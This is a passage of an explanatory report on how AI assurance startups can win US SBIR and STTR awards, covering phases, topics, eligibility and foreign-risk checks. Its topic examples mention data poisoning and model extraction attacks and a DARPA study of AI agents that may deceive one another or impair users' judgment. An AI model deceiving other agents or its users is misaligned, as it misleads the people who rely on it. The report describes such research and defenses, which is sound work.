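# SBIR and STTR awards as an entry route for AI assurance startups

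## How the SBIR and STTR programs work

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) programs reserve part of the United States government's research money for small companies. Eleven federal agencies run an SBIR program, and six of those also run an STTR program. Each agency picks its own subjects and winners and pays the winners in phases, first a small sum for a feasibility study and then a larger one for a prototype. Since 1982 the two programs have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 small businesses, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law*.

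Congress authorizes the SBIR and STTR programs for a few years at a time, and it let both lapse on 30 September 2025. On 13 April 2026, President Trump signed a law that revived them through 30 September 2031 and changed several rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) is a short guide to the law.

Some applicants work in AI assurance, which means testing, verifying, monitoring or securing an AI system so that others have grounds to rely on it. Their products are usually software. Robustness tests measure how far a model's accuracy drops when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. Monitoring tools track a deployed model and raise an alarm when the incoming data or the error rate shifts. Attack detection tools look for inputs built to fool or hijack the model. Evaluation tools score a model on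 a fixed set of tasks, often so that a buyer can compare models.

An Air Force intelligence squadron might use a vision model trained on desert footage to count vehicles in drone video, then start flying over snow. A monitoring product would compare each new batch of video with the training footage, measure the mismatch, and warn the analyst that the counts may be unreliable. A small firm that has never sold to the government needs a way to reach both the analyst, who would use the product, and the Air Force, which would buy it. An SBIR award is one way, because it pays the firm to adapt its product to a military problem before anyone has committed to buying it.

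### Why Congress created them

Congress created SBIR in 1982 to stimulate innovation, make more use of small businesses in meeting federal research needs, bring socially and economically disadvantaged people into technological work, and increase private-sector sales of technology that began in federal research. In 1992, Congress gave more weight to commercial results, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026). The same 1992 law created STTR to move research from universities and federal laboratories into products by requiring a company and a research institution to work together.

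The National Academies describe the programs' statutory goals as being in tension with one another. For example, a program officer who needs a part for one particular aircraft may be delighted with a firm whose only customer is the Air Force, even though that firm has failed by the standard of private-sector sales. This tension explains part of the long dispute over companies that win award after award.

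### Where the money comes from

Agencies must fund both programs by setting aside part of their extramural research and development budgets for small firms, since neither program has its own appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) defines extramural research as federally funded work done by outsiders, such as companies and universities, rather than by an agency's own employees in government facilities. An agency with an extramural budget of $100 million or more must put at least 3.2 percent of it into SBIR, and one with $1 billion or more must also put at least 0.45 percent into STTR.

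The shares began much lower. SBIR's was 0.2 percent in fiscal year 1983 and 1.25 percent by 1986, while STTR's started at 0.05 percent in 1994. The programs have expanded because Congress has since raised both shares several times and agency research budgets have grown.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) coordinates the programs, writes the common rules and reports to Congress. The participating agencies, not the SBA, pay for the awards. In fiscal year 2022, the latest year the SBA's annual reports cover, these agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards and $662.3 million to STTR awards.

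The Department of Defense, which also uses the secondary name Department of War under an executive order, has by far the largest program. Regina Sims, who directs the department's SBIR and STTR office, put the program's spending at about $3.1 billion a year in a May 2026 briefing covered in Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*. The Department of Agriculture's program, by comparison, has a budget of $42 million. Sims also listed six technology areas the department wants to fund, including applied artificial intelligence.

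In fiscal year 2023, the Defense Department's SBIR and STTR programs totaled nearly $2.9 billion. The National Academies calculate that this was about 2 percent of the department's $145 billion for research, development, test and evaluation, and about 0.3 percent of all its spending. The first share is lower than the 3.65 percent that the two set-asides add up to because the set-asides apply only to extramural research spending. The department's comptroller transfers the money out of the research accounts, and it never appears as a request in the annual budget. The National Academies committee thought that the department's budget documents give Congress far less information about SBIR and STTR than about other defense research.

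The total for 2026 could differ. AFWERX is the Air Force Research Laboratory office that runs both programs for the Air Force and, through SpaceWERX, the Space Force. In April it told firms that a section of that year's defense appropriations act prorates the SBIR budget (AFWERX, 2026). It expected a significant effect on its own funds but had not yet determined how large.

### The three phases

Every agency follows the three-phase structure set out in the Small Business Administration's *Policy Directives*. That text predates the 2026 law, which kept the three phases.

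| Phase | What the money is for | Normal length | Most an agency can pay without a waiver | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Showing that an idea is feasible | 6 months for SBIR, 1 year for STTR | $323,090 | The agency, from its set-aside |
| Phase II | Building and demonstrating a prototype | Up to 2 years | $2,153,927 | The agency, from its set-aside |
| Phase III | Further development, sale or use | No limit | No limit | Private investors and customers, or other federal budgets |

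An agency keeps Phase I awards small so that it can learn whether an idea has technical merit, and whether the firm does good work, before it spends much more. It may fund several competing solutions to the same problem. The firm in the drone example might run its software on sample footage and report how often the software raised the alarm when it should have and how often it raised a false alarm.

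In Phase II, the same firm would build a version that runs alongside the squadron's model and let analysts try it. Every Phase I winner may apply, and agencies cannot limit the competition to firms they invite, but they don't have to fund any particular proposal. A winning firm can later receive one "sequential" Phase II award to continue the same project. This second award has the same ceiling as the first, so one project could receive about $4.3 million in ordinary Phase II money without a waiver. The 2026 law added a follow-on called the Strategic Breakthrough Award, worth up to $30 million for firms that can find matching funds.

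A firm that has already shown feasibility by other means can skip Phase I and go straight to the prototype under a Direct to Phase II award. The Department of Defense is one of the few agencies with the authority to make these awards. This route can suit an AI assurance company whose commercial product is already in use, because the company may already have the evidence of feasibility it needs.

Unlike the first two phases, Phase III receives no money from the programs. The term covers any later work that "derives from, extends, or completes" an earlier award and that someone pays for from another source. If the Air Force bought the drone monitor for twenty squadrons out of its operating budget, that would be Phase III, as would work on a civilian version funded by a private investor. The main legal advantage of Phase III status is that an agency can award the work to the original firm without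 holding a new competition, but a budget holder still has to want the product and have funds for it.

Sources give different numbers for the award ceilings in the table. The basic award sizes are $150,000 for Phase I and $1 million for Phase II. The Small Business Administration adjusts these for inflation, and an agency may exceed the adjusted amounts by up to 50 percent without the administration's permission. By October 2024 the resulting ceilings were $314,363 and $2,095,748, according to the Small Business Administration's *About SBIR and STTR*. The newer pair in the table comes from OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?*, a guide for applicants whose figures were checked against the official site on 11 August 2026. Granted AI, a grants listing service, lists the same figures. They are probably right, because they are 2.8 percent above the 2024 ceilings, about what an inflation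 adjustment would add. A firm drawing up a budget should still use the limit in the call it is answering.

Most firms should not expect an award at the ceiling. The National Academies put the average Defense Phase I award at $150,000 over 12 months and the typical Phase II award at $1 million over 24 months. At a software company, $150,000 may cover little more than one engineer. NASA's *SBIR/STTR Phase I* lists a maximum of $225,000 for 2026. The Department of Agriculture pays $125,000 to $175,000 for Phase I and $600,000 for Phase II, according to the Small Business Administration's *Participating Federal Agencies*. Awards for medical research can be larger because the National Institutes of Health can exceed the normal limits on subjects for which it has a waiver. Its National Institute on Aging lists budgets of up to $700,000 for Phase I and $3 million for Phase II.

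### Contracts, grants and ownership

Each agency decides whether to make its awards as contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Defense Department awards are contracts, under which the firm undertakes a defined piece of research and development and the department pays either a fixed price or the firm's costs. NIH funds its STTR projects with grants, which are financial assistance toward a project the agency has approved.

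Whether an award is a grant or a contract tends to depend on what the agency wants from it. NIH hopes that companies will sell to hospitals or patients and does not generally expect to buy the result itself. The National Science Foundation (NSF) likewise states that its programs do not solicit technologies for the agency to buy. The Department of Defense has its own uses for what it funds and may become the customer, which is the main reason an AI assurance firm seeking a government buyer would look there first. Contracts involve more paperwork, and OpenGrants warns that they can subject a five-person company to acquisition and cost accounting rules it has never had to satisfy.

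The government takes no equity or board seat under either form. Agencies cannot require matching funds for an ordinary Phase I or Phase II award, and they must generally allow the firm a reasonable profit.

The firm also owns the software and data it develops. For at least twenty years from the award, the government may use that software internally but may not release it for commercial or manufacturing purposes without the firm's written permission. This protection matters a great deal to a company whose whole product is code, but it depends on the firm marking what it delivers with the proper legend. The government gets unlimited rights in anything delivered unmarked, although a firm that forgets the legend has six months to ask for a correction.

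### How STTR differs from SBIR

An STTR award requires a research partner, either a nonprofit institution such as a university or a federally funded research and development center (a laboratory that an outside organization runs for the government). The firm must do at least 40 percent of the research and development, and the partner at least 30 percent. Each agency measures these shares in either dollars or hours of labor. On a $1 million award measured in dollars, the firm must do at least $400,000 of the work and the partner at least $300,000. The remaining $300,000 can go to either of them or to a third party. Agencies cannot waive these minimums because they are set by statute.

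SBIR leaves the choice of a partner to the firm but limits how much work the firm can hand over. The firm must do at least two-thirds of the research itself in Phase I and at least half in Phase II, though the official in charge of the award can occasionally approve an exception.

The programs also differ in who can lead the research. The lead researcher on an SBIR project must spend more than half of their working time employed by the company. On an STTR project, the lead researcher can normally work for either the company or its partner research institution, so a professor can run the project without leaving the university. The award always goes to the company, which must manage the project. Before the money arrives, the company and the institution must agree in writing on who will own the resulting intellectual property.

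STTR therefore suits a startup built on, for example, a robustness test from a university laboratory whose inventor plans to stay there. An STTR proposal takes longer to prepare because the firm has to deal with the university's contracts office and intellectual property policy. STTR also has less money, roughly one dollar for every seven in SBIR. Until this year STTR firms could not skip Phase I, but the 2026 law created a Direct to Phase II route for them as well. Sims said in May that the Air Force aimed to publish its first such topic in July.

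## Finding a topic that fits an AI assurance product

A firm can send the Air Force an SBIR proposal only in response to a topic, which is a published call with a problem or field of interest, a spending limit and a deadline. For an AI assurance firm, the choice of topic often determines which office will oversee the work and might later buy the product.

### How a need becomes a topic

Most Defense Department topics start with a technical point of contact, the government employee who leads the writing of the topic and later helps choose the winners. Military and civilian staff suggest ideas, and officials rank them in discussions within and across programs. According to the National Academies' *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026), this process takes about two months at small organizations and three to four months at larger ones. At DARPA, the department's agency for high-risk research, the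 deputy director approves each topic, while the Army assigns this to teams of "technology brokers".

In the drone example, an engineer who supports the intelligence squadron might notice that the vehicle counts are inaccurate over snow. The engineer would describe the problem, find a program office willing to sponsor it, and compete with colleagues proposing other problems. If the problem were selected, firms would read about it several months later.

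Companies have some influence at this stage. The Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency invite large defense contractors to comment on possible topics. Officials confirmed in AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026) that such contractors have helped program offices with topic ideas, but an Air Force program office must still write and submit the topic based on its own requirement. A small firm with a contact in a program office could presumably suggest topics too, but this would not entitle it to the award.

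Program offices can also send AFWERX requests at any time, and it gives the offices it selects money to spend on their topics. An official who is curious about AI monitoring doesn't need to find the first $2 million in an existing budget if AFWERX selects their office.

### Release dates and topic numbers

All the military services publish their topics on one website, the Defense SBIR/STTR Innovation Portal. The department moved to monthly releases in fiscal year 2025, and new topics normally appear on the first Wednesday of the month. For about three weeks, known as the pre-release period, firms can read the topics but can't submit proposals. The portal then accepts proposals for four weeks.

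The lapse limited fiscal year 2026 to six releases. AFWERX's *Post-Reauthorization Update & Path Forward* (2026) dates the first to 13 April. The sixth came out on 2 September, opened on 23 September and had a closing date of 21 October. The first release of fiscal year 2027 followed on 7 October with 25 topics, according to Granted's *DARPA & Defense* (2026).

A firm that checks the portal on release day has about seven weeks to prepare a proposal. The pre-release weeks are especially valuable because the firm can question the topic's author directly during them, as well as through the portal. AFWERX recommends the portal because its answers are more standardized. The drone firm might ask which vision model its monitor has to work with, whether the squadron can share footage of snow, and which office would pay for the product after Phase II.

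A firm can tell from the topic number whether a call is worth opening. AFWERX's *Understanding SBIR/STTR Solicitation Topic Numbers* (2025) explains the format, and the table shows how it applies to an April 2026 topic, DAF26BZ01-NV008.

| Characters | Meaning here | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| DAF | Department of the Air Force | Other prefixes for other services and agencies |
| 26 | Fiscal year 2026 | |
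| B | SBIR | T for STTR |
| Z | Broad agency announcement, a call for research proposals | X for a commercial solutions opening, a call for innovative commercial products |
| 01 | First release of the year | |
| N | Phase I | D for Direct to Phase II, or for a topic that accepts both |
| V | Conventional topic | P for an open topic |
| 008 | Eighth Air Force topic | 500 and above for the Space Force |

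It is safer to read the two digits after "Z" as a release number. AFWERX wrote the guide before the lapse and defined them as the month of the fiscal year, so 01 would have meant October 2025. The April 2026 topics carried 01, however, and the September topics 06.

### Conventional topics, open topics and Direct to Phase II

The two main kinds of topic are conventional and open. In a conventional topic, the agency defines the need and firms propose solutions. In an open topic, the agency offers a broad subject, and each firm proposes both a need and a solution. Neither the statute nor the Small Business Administration's rules define these terms, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, worked out definitions with the agencies and used them in *Agencies Broadly Solicit Ideas, but Clearer Guidance Could Improve DOD Efforts* (2024).

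AFWERX calls its conventional topics "specific topics". The table compares the terms in AFWERX's *Specific Topic*, as of June 2026, with those in its *Open Topic*, which date from early 2025.

| | Conventional topic | Open topic |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the need | An Air Force or Space Force office | The firm |
| Who may become the buyer | The office behind the topic | An office that the firm has to find |
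| What a firm needs for Phase II | Phase I results | Phase I results and a signed Customer Memorandum |
| Phase I maximum | $200,000 over 6 months | $75,000 for SBIR or $110,000 for STTR, over 3 months |
| Phase II maximum | $2 million over 24 months | $1.25 million for SBIR or $1.8 million for STTR, over 21 months |

A conventional topic gives an assurance firm a known customer from the start. But the topic exists only if an official has already recognized that an AI system might fail and persuaded colleagues that the problem is worth funding. In many organizations that buy AI, this has not happened yet.

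An open topic lets the firm make the argument itself, but the firm then has three months to find a willing end user, such as the squadron's analyst, and a willing customer, usually a program office, which would have to bring the product into service. Both sign the Customer Memorandum, which states that they intend to work with the firm but does not commit them to buy anything. Assurance firms may find this harder than most because their product depends on someone else's. The analyst might want the drone monitor, while the office responsible for the vision model might worry that it will reveal faults in a model the office bought.

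Open topics are also more competitive. In fiscal year 2023, the Defense Department funded 16 percent of 8,281 open-topic proposals and 24 percent of 7,742 conventional ones, according to GAO's *Clearer Guidance Could Improve Award Data to More Effectively Measure Outcomes* (2025). Defense officials told GAO that open-topic proposals do not always match the department's priorities, which lowers their success rate. AFWERX reported in April 2026 that it had recently received 10,000 to 12,000 proposals a year and made 1,200 to 1,800 awards, a success rate between 10 and 18 percent.

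An agency can offer Direct to Phase II under either kind of topic. The instructions in the U.S. Air Force's *24.1 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Direct to Phase II (D2P2)*, which covered topics that closed in early 2024, show how strictly the Air Force can judge a firm's evidence of feasibility:

- The evidence could not rest on, or "logically extend from", any federally funded SBIR or STTR work.
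- The firm or its lead researcher had to have done a substantial part of the earlier work.
- The Air Force would not evaluate a proposal that failed either test.
- The evidence had no page limit, but reviewers ignored marketing material.

The drone firm could submit its alarm and false-alarm figures from tests on a commercial customer's video, but a sales presentation would not help. A firm that had built its monitor under a Navy Phase I award would have to seek an ordinary Phase II award instead. A first-time applicant with paying customers can therefore have an advantage here over a firm with a long record in the program.

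The Air Force's first release under the 2026 law did not yet use the new Direct to Phase II route for STTR, since its only STTR topic was a Phase I call about antennas for jamming. The route could help a university spinout that already has years of laboratory results for its robustness test. If the Air Force applies its SBIR evidence rule to STTR, a professor who leads the project could presumably rely on those results, as long as neither SBIR nor STTR funded them.

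### AFWERX's open topics since 2018

AFWERX began its open topics in June 2018 to attract companies new to defense, give them more freedom in what they proposed, and get commercial products to the Air Force faster. By the end of fiscal year 2020, open topics had largely replaced the Air Force's conventional ones.

*Air Force Had Success in Some Areas with New Awards Process* (GAO, 2022) compares open-topic and conventional award winners using data for fiscal years 2016 to 2020. About 43 percent of the 1,001 open-topic winners had never held a federal contract, compared with 14 percent of the 771 conventional winners. The Air Force also issued Phase I open-topic awards 108 to 126 days faster on average than conventional ones in 2019 and 2020.

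These figures are good evidence that newcomers used the open route, but weaker evidence that the format attracted them, because the Air Force was expanding its whole program and recruiting startups at the same time. The speed of open-topic awards may be due more to staffing than to the breadth of the topics. Defense officials told GAO in 2025 that AFWERX sets aside periods when its contracting staff only issue open-topic awards, while conventional awards go through the contracting staff of the organization that sponsored the topic.

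Congress liked the results enough to require every participating part of the Defense Department to run at least one open topic a year, starting in fiscal year 2023. Smaller agencies told the National Academies that they received more proposals than they could review, had trouble finding qualified reviewers, and saw many proposals unrelated to their needs. DARPA wanted "tailored" open topics to limit the number of proposals.

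Five of 12 defense organizations complied in name only, with open topics no broader than their conventional ones. GAO found this by scoring 507 Defense Department topics from fiscal year 2023 on how narrowly each defined the problem and the solution. GAO also found in 2025 that at three agencies, more than a third of the solicitations labeled conventional were as broad as other agencies' open ones. An assurance firm that searches only for open topics could therefore miss conventional calls broad enough to fit its product.

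In April 2026, AFWERX announced that it was replacing traditional open topics with focused open topics. Firms may still propose different kinds of solutions, but only to capability gaps that the Air Force or Space Force has already identified. AFWERX said it would offer fewer open topics and aim for larger awards, with more of them in Phase II.

The National Academies found that open-topic projects often lack a natural "transition partner", meaning an office ready to take over the technology and pay for it. A startup could win $75,000, spend three months calling squadrons, and end up with a report that no office had requested. To address this, AFWERX now plans to group companies into cohorts around a shared need. Its director, Colonel Nathan Stuckey, said the aim was to match companies with "validated demand and clear funding pathways" (quoted by Clouse in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR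 solicitations following reauthorization*).

The drawback for an assurance firm is that it can no longer win money to persuade the Air Force that an AI system needs monitoring. The Air Force must have accepted that need, or a larger one that includes it, before the firm applies.

### What four AI assurance topics asked for

Four topics from 2023 to 2026 show how differently the government can describe the same kind of product.

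**Securing models against attack.** The Air Force published topic AF241-D003 on 29 November 2023 and closed it on 7 February 2024, according to *Securing AI/ML Models Against Adversarial Threats*, a page on the contract listing site HigherGov. The Air Force wanted a prototype that could find weaknesses in the machine-learning models used for command and control, and defend those models against several kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to cause an error, such as a painted pattern that hides a truck from a vision model. In data poisoning, the attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model by stealing its design or parameters. The Air Force also wanted to know how much computing power each defense would use.

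The topic accepted only Direct to Phase II proposals, and applicants had to show earlier research on both finding these weaknesses and defending against them. The Air Force disqualified any proposal that exceeded $1.8 million or 24 months. The winner would install, integrate and demonstrate its prototype, explain how the Air Force could adopt and maintain it, and report at least quarterly. The Air Force set no performance target and did not name a model to protect or a program office to buy the result. A careful applicant would have used the pre-release period to find out whose models it would defend.

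Two of the other 25 topics in the same release also touched on assurance and had the same limits. One covered explanations of decisions made by reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, and the other covered trustworthy generative AI for data about command and communications systems.

**Testing the Army's models.** The Army ran a prize competition, xTechScalable AI 2, before it accepted any SBIR proposals on this topic. The competition offered up to $603,000 in prizes and based its subjects on the needs of Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build a shared pipeline for AI models. Firms had to submit short papers by 17 May 2024, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechScalable AI 2 offers cash prizes and contracts toward Project Linchpin* (2024). The Army received more than 200 applications, gave 16 teams $10,000 each and picked 12 finalists, according to Comanse's *xTech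 Scalable AI 2 Competition* (2024). Only the winners could submit an SBIR proposal, so a firm that first noticed the topic when the portal began taking proposals in October had missed the entry deadline by five months.

The U.S. Army's *xTechScalable AI 2 Component-Specific Proposal Instructions* (2024) set out three subjects for the competition, two of which were assurance problems. For the first, automated risk assessment, the Army wanted tools that could identify and measure an AI model's risks and suggest ways to reduce them, even for "black box" models whose workings it cannot inspect. The second was testing and evaluation, including tools to detect outdated training data, check label quality, measure how well a model performs on noisy inputs, and catch leaks of sensitive information. The drone monitor would have fitted the second subject well, because the Army specifically described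 the problem of a changing environment that makes old training data unrepresentative.

A company could request up to $250,000 for a six-month Phase I, which would produce a feasibility study and a demonstration of the concept, or apply directly for Phase II, with up to $2 million over 18 months. In Phase II, it would build prototypes that soldiers could operate easily, and the Army would give them to selected units to try. The testing subject led to at least one Phase II award, to Striveworks, according to Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II*.

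**Monitoring autonomous aircraft.** The Air Force issued topic DAF26BZ01-NV008, on teams of uncrewed aircraft that plan missions together, in April 2026 and closed it on 3 June. According to the topic text reproduced in HigherGov's *Runtime Assured Autonomy*, the Air Force considers the planning software too complex and unpredictable to certify fully, and expects to update it too often for the slow certification process. It therefore wanted a second system to monitor the planning software in flight.

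The monitor would detect unsafe behavior, such as a path that the aircraft cannot physically fly, and bad decisions, such as sending the aircraft with the least fuel to the farthest target. When it found a fault, it might send the aircraft to circle at a safe point while the planning software restarted, switch to simpler software, or order the aircraft home. The Air Force asked firms to concentrate on bad decisions, which are harder to recognize. It also warned against false alarms, since a monitor that shuts down working software during an emergency could do more harm than the faults it was meant to catch.

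Phase I was a feasibility study with an initial design, a set of failure scenarios and simple desktop simulations. Firms could use their own models and needed no government data, which helps a newcomer. Phase II would bring more realistic simulations, then tests of working software in a real-time laboratory. Flight tests on small drones would wait until Phase III. The topic text gives no award amounts, but AFWERX's general limits for conventional topics that June were $200,000 for Phase I and $2 million for Phase II. The Air Force also named possible customers, including its own research directorates and the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base. The need recurs, since the Air Force had already issued a topic on the same technique, which HigherGov lists as *Innovative Concepts for Runtime Assurance Technologies*.

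**Observing AI agents in a market.** DARPA published topic DPA26BZ06-DV026 on 2 September 2026. The agency was concerned that AI agents might carry hidden biases, impair their users' judgment, or deceive one another. It wanted a simulated market in which agents bid against each other while reacting to a changing news feed. Researchers could compare the bids with human behavior in markets to look for tendencies that nobody had thought to define as harmful. The test could rely on an agent's inputs and outputs alone, so a firm would not need access to the underlying model.

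DARPA attached its payments to dated results. In the 12-month first phase, a firm would deliver:

- a report on the market's design by month 2
- a report on how the agents interact, and how the system would grow, by month 6
- a demonstration with agents drawn from at least ten different language models by month 9
- a working market with an allocative efficiency above 90 percent by month 12

Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that a market achieves. Phase II would last 24 months and add simulated human traders by month 6. Reports on reactions to news and on cooperation and deception would be due between months 12 and 18, and the finished software, including source code, by month 21. A firm could go directly to Phase II if it already had a market that met the Phase I criteria.

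DARPA's notice does not list an award amount, but Granted's *DARPA's Biggest Single-Tranche AI Award This Cycle* (2026) puts it at $1.8 million. DARPA gives the deadline as 23 October, while Granted gives it as 21 October. The earlier date matches the department's schedule for that release and was the safer one for applicants to work to.

Of the four, DARPA's topic gives the clearest test of success and the least sign of a military buyer. DARPA expects later sales to come from AI companies that want such benchmarks to defend themselves in lawsuits. The Army's competition had loose performance goals, but it was backed by an existing AI program and had soldiers to try the product. A startup that needs a government customer would probably do better with a topic like the Army's, while one that needs a respected technical result to show commercial buyers might prefer one like DARPA's.

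### Whether the 2026 priorities leave room for assurance

AI assurance does not appear by name in AFWERX's published priorities. The Air Force cohorts cover collaborative combat aircraft, battle management and communications, contested logistics, defenses against drones, manufacturing and readiness, small drones, and weapons technology. The department's wider list includes applied artificial intelligence, which refers more to using AI than to checking it. Of the ten new Air Force and Space Force topics that AFWERX listed in April, Runtime Assured Autonomy was the only one with assurance in its title.

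That topic still shows how assurance can fit. The Air Force wants uncrewed combat aircraft but cannot certify the software that would fly them, and a monitor could shorten the delay. The capability gap is the aircraft, and assurance is part of the solution. The drone firm could similarly argue, under small drones or battle management, that its monitor would let the squadron use a vision model where analysts now distrust it.

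This favors products tied to a particular military system. A company with a general tool for scoring language models would have to pick one system and adapt the tool to it, which takes time and may move the product away from what its commercial customers need. Security tools may have another opening, since the Space Force lists defensive cyber operations among its upcoming interests.

On 30 June 2026, AFWERX made a Phase I award for monitoring the health of AI models in drones, according to OrangeSlices AI's *ResilienX Wins AFWERX SBIR Phase I for Explainable AI Model-Health Monitoring* (2026). The award came through an open topic, the older and broader route. It may be a late result of the earlier system, however, and one award is weak evidence of how many will follow.

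Topic titles seldom mention assurance, so firms need to search the full text of each release. Useful search terms include "runtime assurance", "test and evaluation", "adversarial", "explainable" and "data drift". Both 2026 topics above also carried the tag "Trusted AI and Autonomy", a category from the department's older list of technology areas. Expired topics are also worth reading because, according to AFWERX, they indicate past demand and may name an official to approach.

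### Civilian options at NSF and NIST

A firm that finds no suitable military topic can try the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that publishes the government's voluntary AI risk management framework. GAO classifies all NSF and Commerce awards from fiscal year 2023 as open-topic. An assurance firm can therefore propose a problem that officials have not specified, such as a hospital's need to know when a diagnostic model has become unreliable.

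NSF has the much larger program of the two. It made 420 awards worth $214.4 million that year, an average of about $510,000 across all phases. The whole Commerce Department, including NIST, made 62 awards worth $19.2 million, an average of about $310,000. NSF also offers STTR awards and Commerce does not, so a startup that wants to share the work formally with a university would have to choose NSF.

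The main disadvantage of NSF is the lack of a government buyer, but a civilian award can still lead to a military one. AFWERX describes a "Cross Agency Transfer" through which the Defense Department can fund the next phase of a project that began at the Department of Energy, and the same process might work for a firm that started at NSF or NIST. An Air Force customer has to request the transfer, so the firm would still need to find an office that wants its product.

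## Qualifying for an award and writing the proposal

Once a topic appears, a firm has about seven weeks to confirm it is eligible and write its proposal. Most young software companies meet the eligibility rules when they start, but a founder can break several later by raising money, hiring abroad or keeping a university job.

### Who can apply

A company and its affiliates can have at most 500 employees in total, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and New Diligence Expectations*. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a ten-person startup controlled by a large corporation would not qualify. The company must meet the size and ownership rules when it receives the award, which may be many months after it submits the proposal. Signing a merger agreement in the meantime could make it ineligible.

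US citizens or lawful permanent residents must own at least 51 percent of the company, according to AFWERX. Suppose a citizen owns 60 percent of a startup and a co-founder on a work visa owns 40 percent. If a venture fund buys 30 percent of the company and both founders are diluted proportionally, the citizen's share falls to 42 percent. The company may then be ineligible, depending on who owns the fund.

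The Small Business Act lets an agency open its SBIR competitions to firms in which several venture funds together hold a majority, provided that no single fund does. The act caps these firms' share of the agency's SBIR money at 25 percent at NIH, NSF and the Department of Energy, and at 15 percent elsewhere. Each agency chooses whether to admit them, so a venture-backed firm should check the solicitation before it starts writing. The same part of the act, which AFWERX cites in its answers to applicants, forbids agencies from using venture investment as a criterion for choosing winners.

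The firm must spend all its SBIR money in the United States unless the government grants an exemption. It can still have staff abroad if it pays them from other funds. AI companies often hire overseas contractors to label images. An assurance firm would have to use labelers in the United States for its SBIR project or pay overseas ones from other funds.

SBIR requires the lead researcher to work mainly for the company, which rules out many academics, who may need to apply through STTR instead. For the same reason, a founder with a full-time job elsewhere would need to leave it, cut its hours, or name someone else as lead.

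The company must also register in three systems. SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, gives it an identification number and lets agencies pay it. The Small Business Administration's Company Registry records its ownership, and the company submits its proposal through the defense portal. SAM.gov can take weeks to approve a new company, so a founder should register before a suitable topic appears.

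Defense Department topics may require applicants to meet a cybersecurity level under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, such as controlling who can log in. Level 2 has 110 and protects sensitive unclassified information, which could include military drone footage. Each topic lists the required level, and AFWERX expects applicants to have reached it already.

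Until 10 November 2026, Air Force applicants could assess themselves at either level. After that date, the department's rollout plan requires outside assessors for many Level 2 contracts, so older advice that a self-assessment is enough may no longer hold. The 2026 law lets winners spend up to $6,500 per Phase I project and $50,000 per Phase II project on outside help, including help with cybersecurity, according to Wiley Rein's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026). Firms get this money only after winning an award, which is too late for a first application.

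### How agencies screen for foreign risk

Congress has required agencies to check applicants for foreign ties since 2022, and the 2026 law makes the checks stricter. An applicant to the Air Force discloses its ties in Volume 7 of the proposal. The 2022 law set the questions, which include:

- whether an owner or senior researcher belongs to a foreign government's talent recruitment program
- whether the firm has a joint venture or subsidiary in a country of concern
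- how much of its investment comes from funds whose leaders have ties to such a country
- whether it has sold or licensed technology there in the past five years

The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus any other that the Secretary of State designates.

GAO's *Selected Agencies Address Foreign Risks and Take Various Approaches to Track Data* (2026), published on 19 November, describes what agencies do with the answers on the disclosure form. GAO examined the Air Force, the Department of Energy, NIH, NASA and NSF, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026). The agencies generally start with these answers and verify them with analytical tools or a counterintelligence review. They then make the award, add conditions that reduce the risk, or refuse the application. Some record the results in automated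 systems and others in spreadsheets.

In fiscal years 2024 and 2025, the five agencies checked more than 28,000 proposals and identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks (about six per hundred proposals). One case involved a researcher who was working as a professor in China, and another involved a company that had not disclosed a foreign business entity. The agencies also recorded more than 11,000 other possible risks (about 39 per hundred proposals), such as problems with patents or cybersecurity. An ordinary software startup is therefore more likely to face questions about its security practices than about its investors. These counts don't show how many proposals the agencies refused.

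The Defense Department's *Due Diligence* page, which predates the 2026 law, calls for a security review of every proposal. NSF and NIH check only the applicants they are considering for an award. The National Academies thought the defense practice was wasteful because most proposals are not funded, and suggested that the department keep a shared database of past checks.

#### What can bar a firm outright

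The 2022 law named three ties that could bar a firm:

- an owner or senior researcher in a malign foreign talent program
- a parent company, subsidiary or other business entity in a country of concern
- an owner or senior researcher with a position at a research institution there

An agency also had to find that the tie caused a problem, such as a conflict of interest or a risk to national security, until *Public Law 119–83* (2026) removed that requirement.

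The new law also requires agencies to refuse a firm whose security risks include a connection to a company or person on any of eight government lists.

| List | Agency that keeps it |
|---|---|
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List | Homeland Security |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury |
| Section 889 list of prohibited telecommunications and surveillance suppliers | Defense |
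| Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Defense |
| Military End User List | Commerce |
| Entity List | Commerce |
| List of Equipment and Services | Federal Communications Commission |
| Withhold Release Orders and Findings List | Customs and Border Protection |

An agency can also refuse a firm because of classified evidence or any other security risk it considers serious enough. Under the statute, a connection to a listed entity bars an applicant only if the connection is a security risk, but there is no minimum for how close it must be. Wiley Rein tells clients that a connection alone bars an applicant, and a firm would be unwise to rely on the statute being slightly narrower.

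The Defense Department turned the law into a decision matrix in July 2026. According to Craft, a company that publishes guidance on these reviews, the matrix adds five lists, including the Treasury's main sanctions list, to the eight in the statute. It replaces the department's old scale of risk levels with three outcomes: a prohibition, an award only if the firm can reduce the risk, or no action. Reviewers now look at owners and key employees as well as the researchers on the project. AFWERX says in *Foreign Risk Evaluation (FRE) Program* that a foreign affiliation does not automatically disqualify a company.

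#### Investors and researchers

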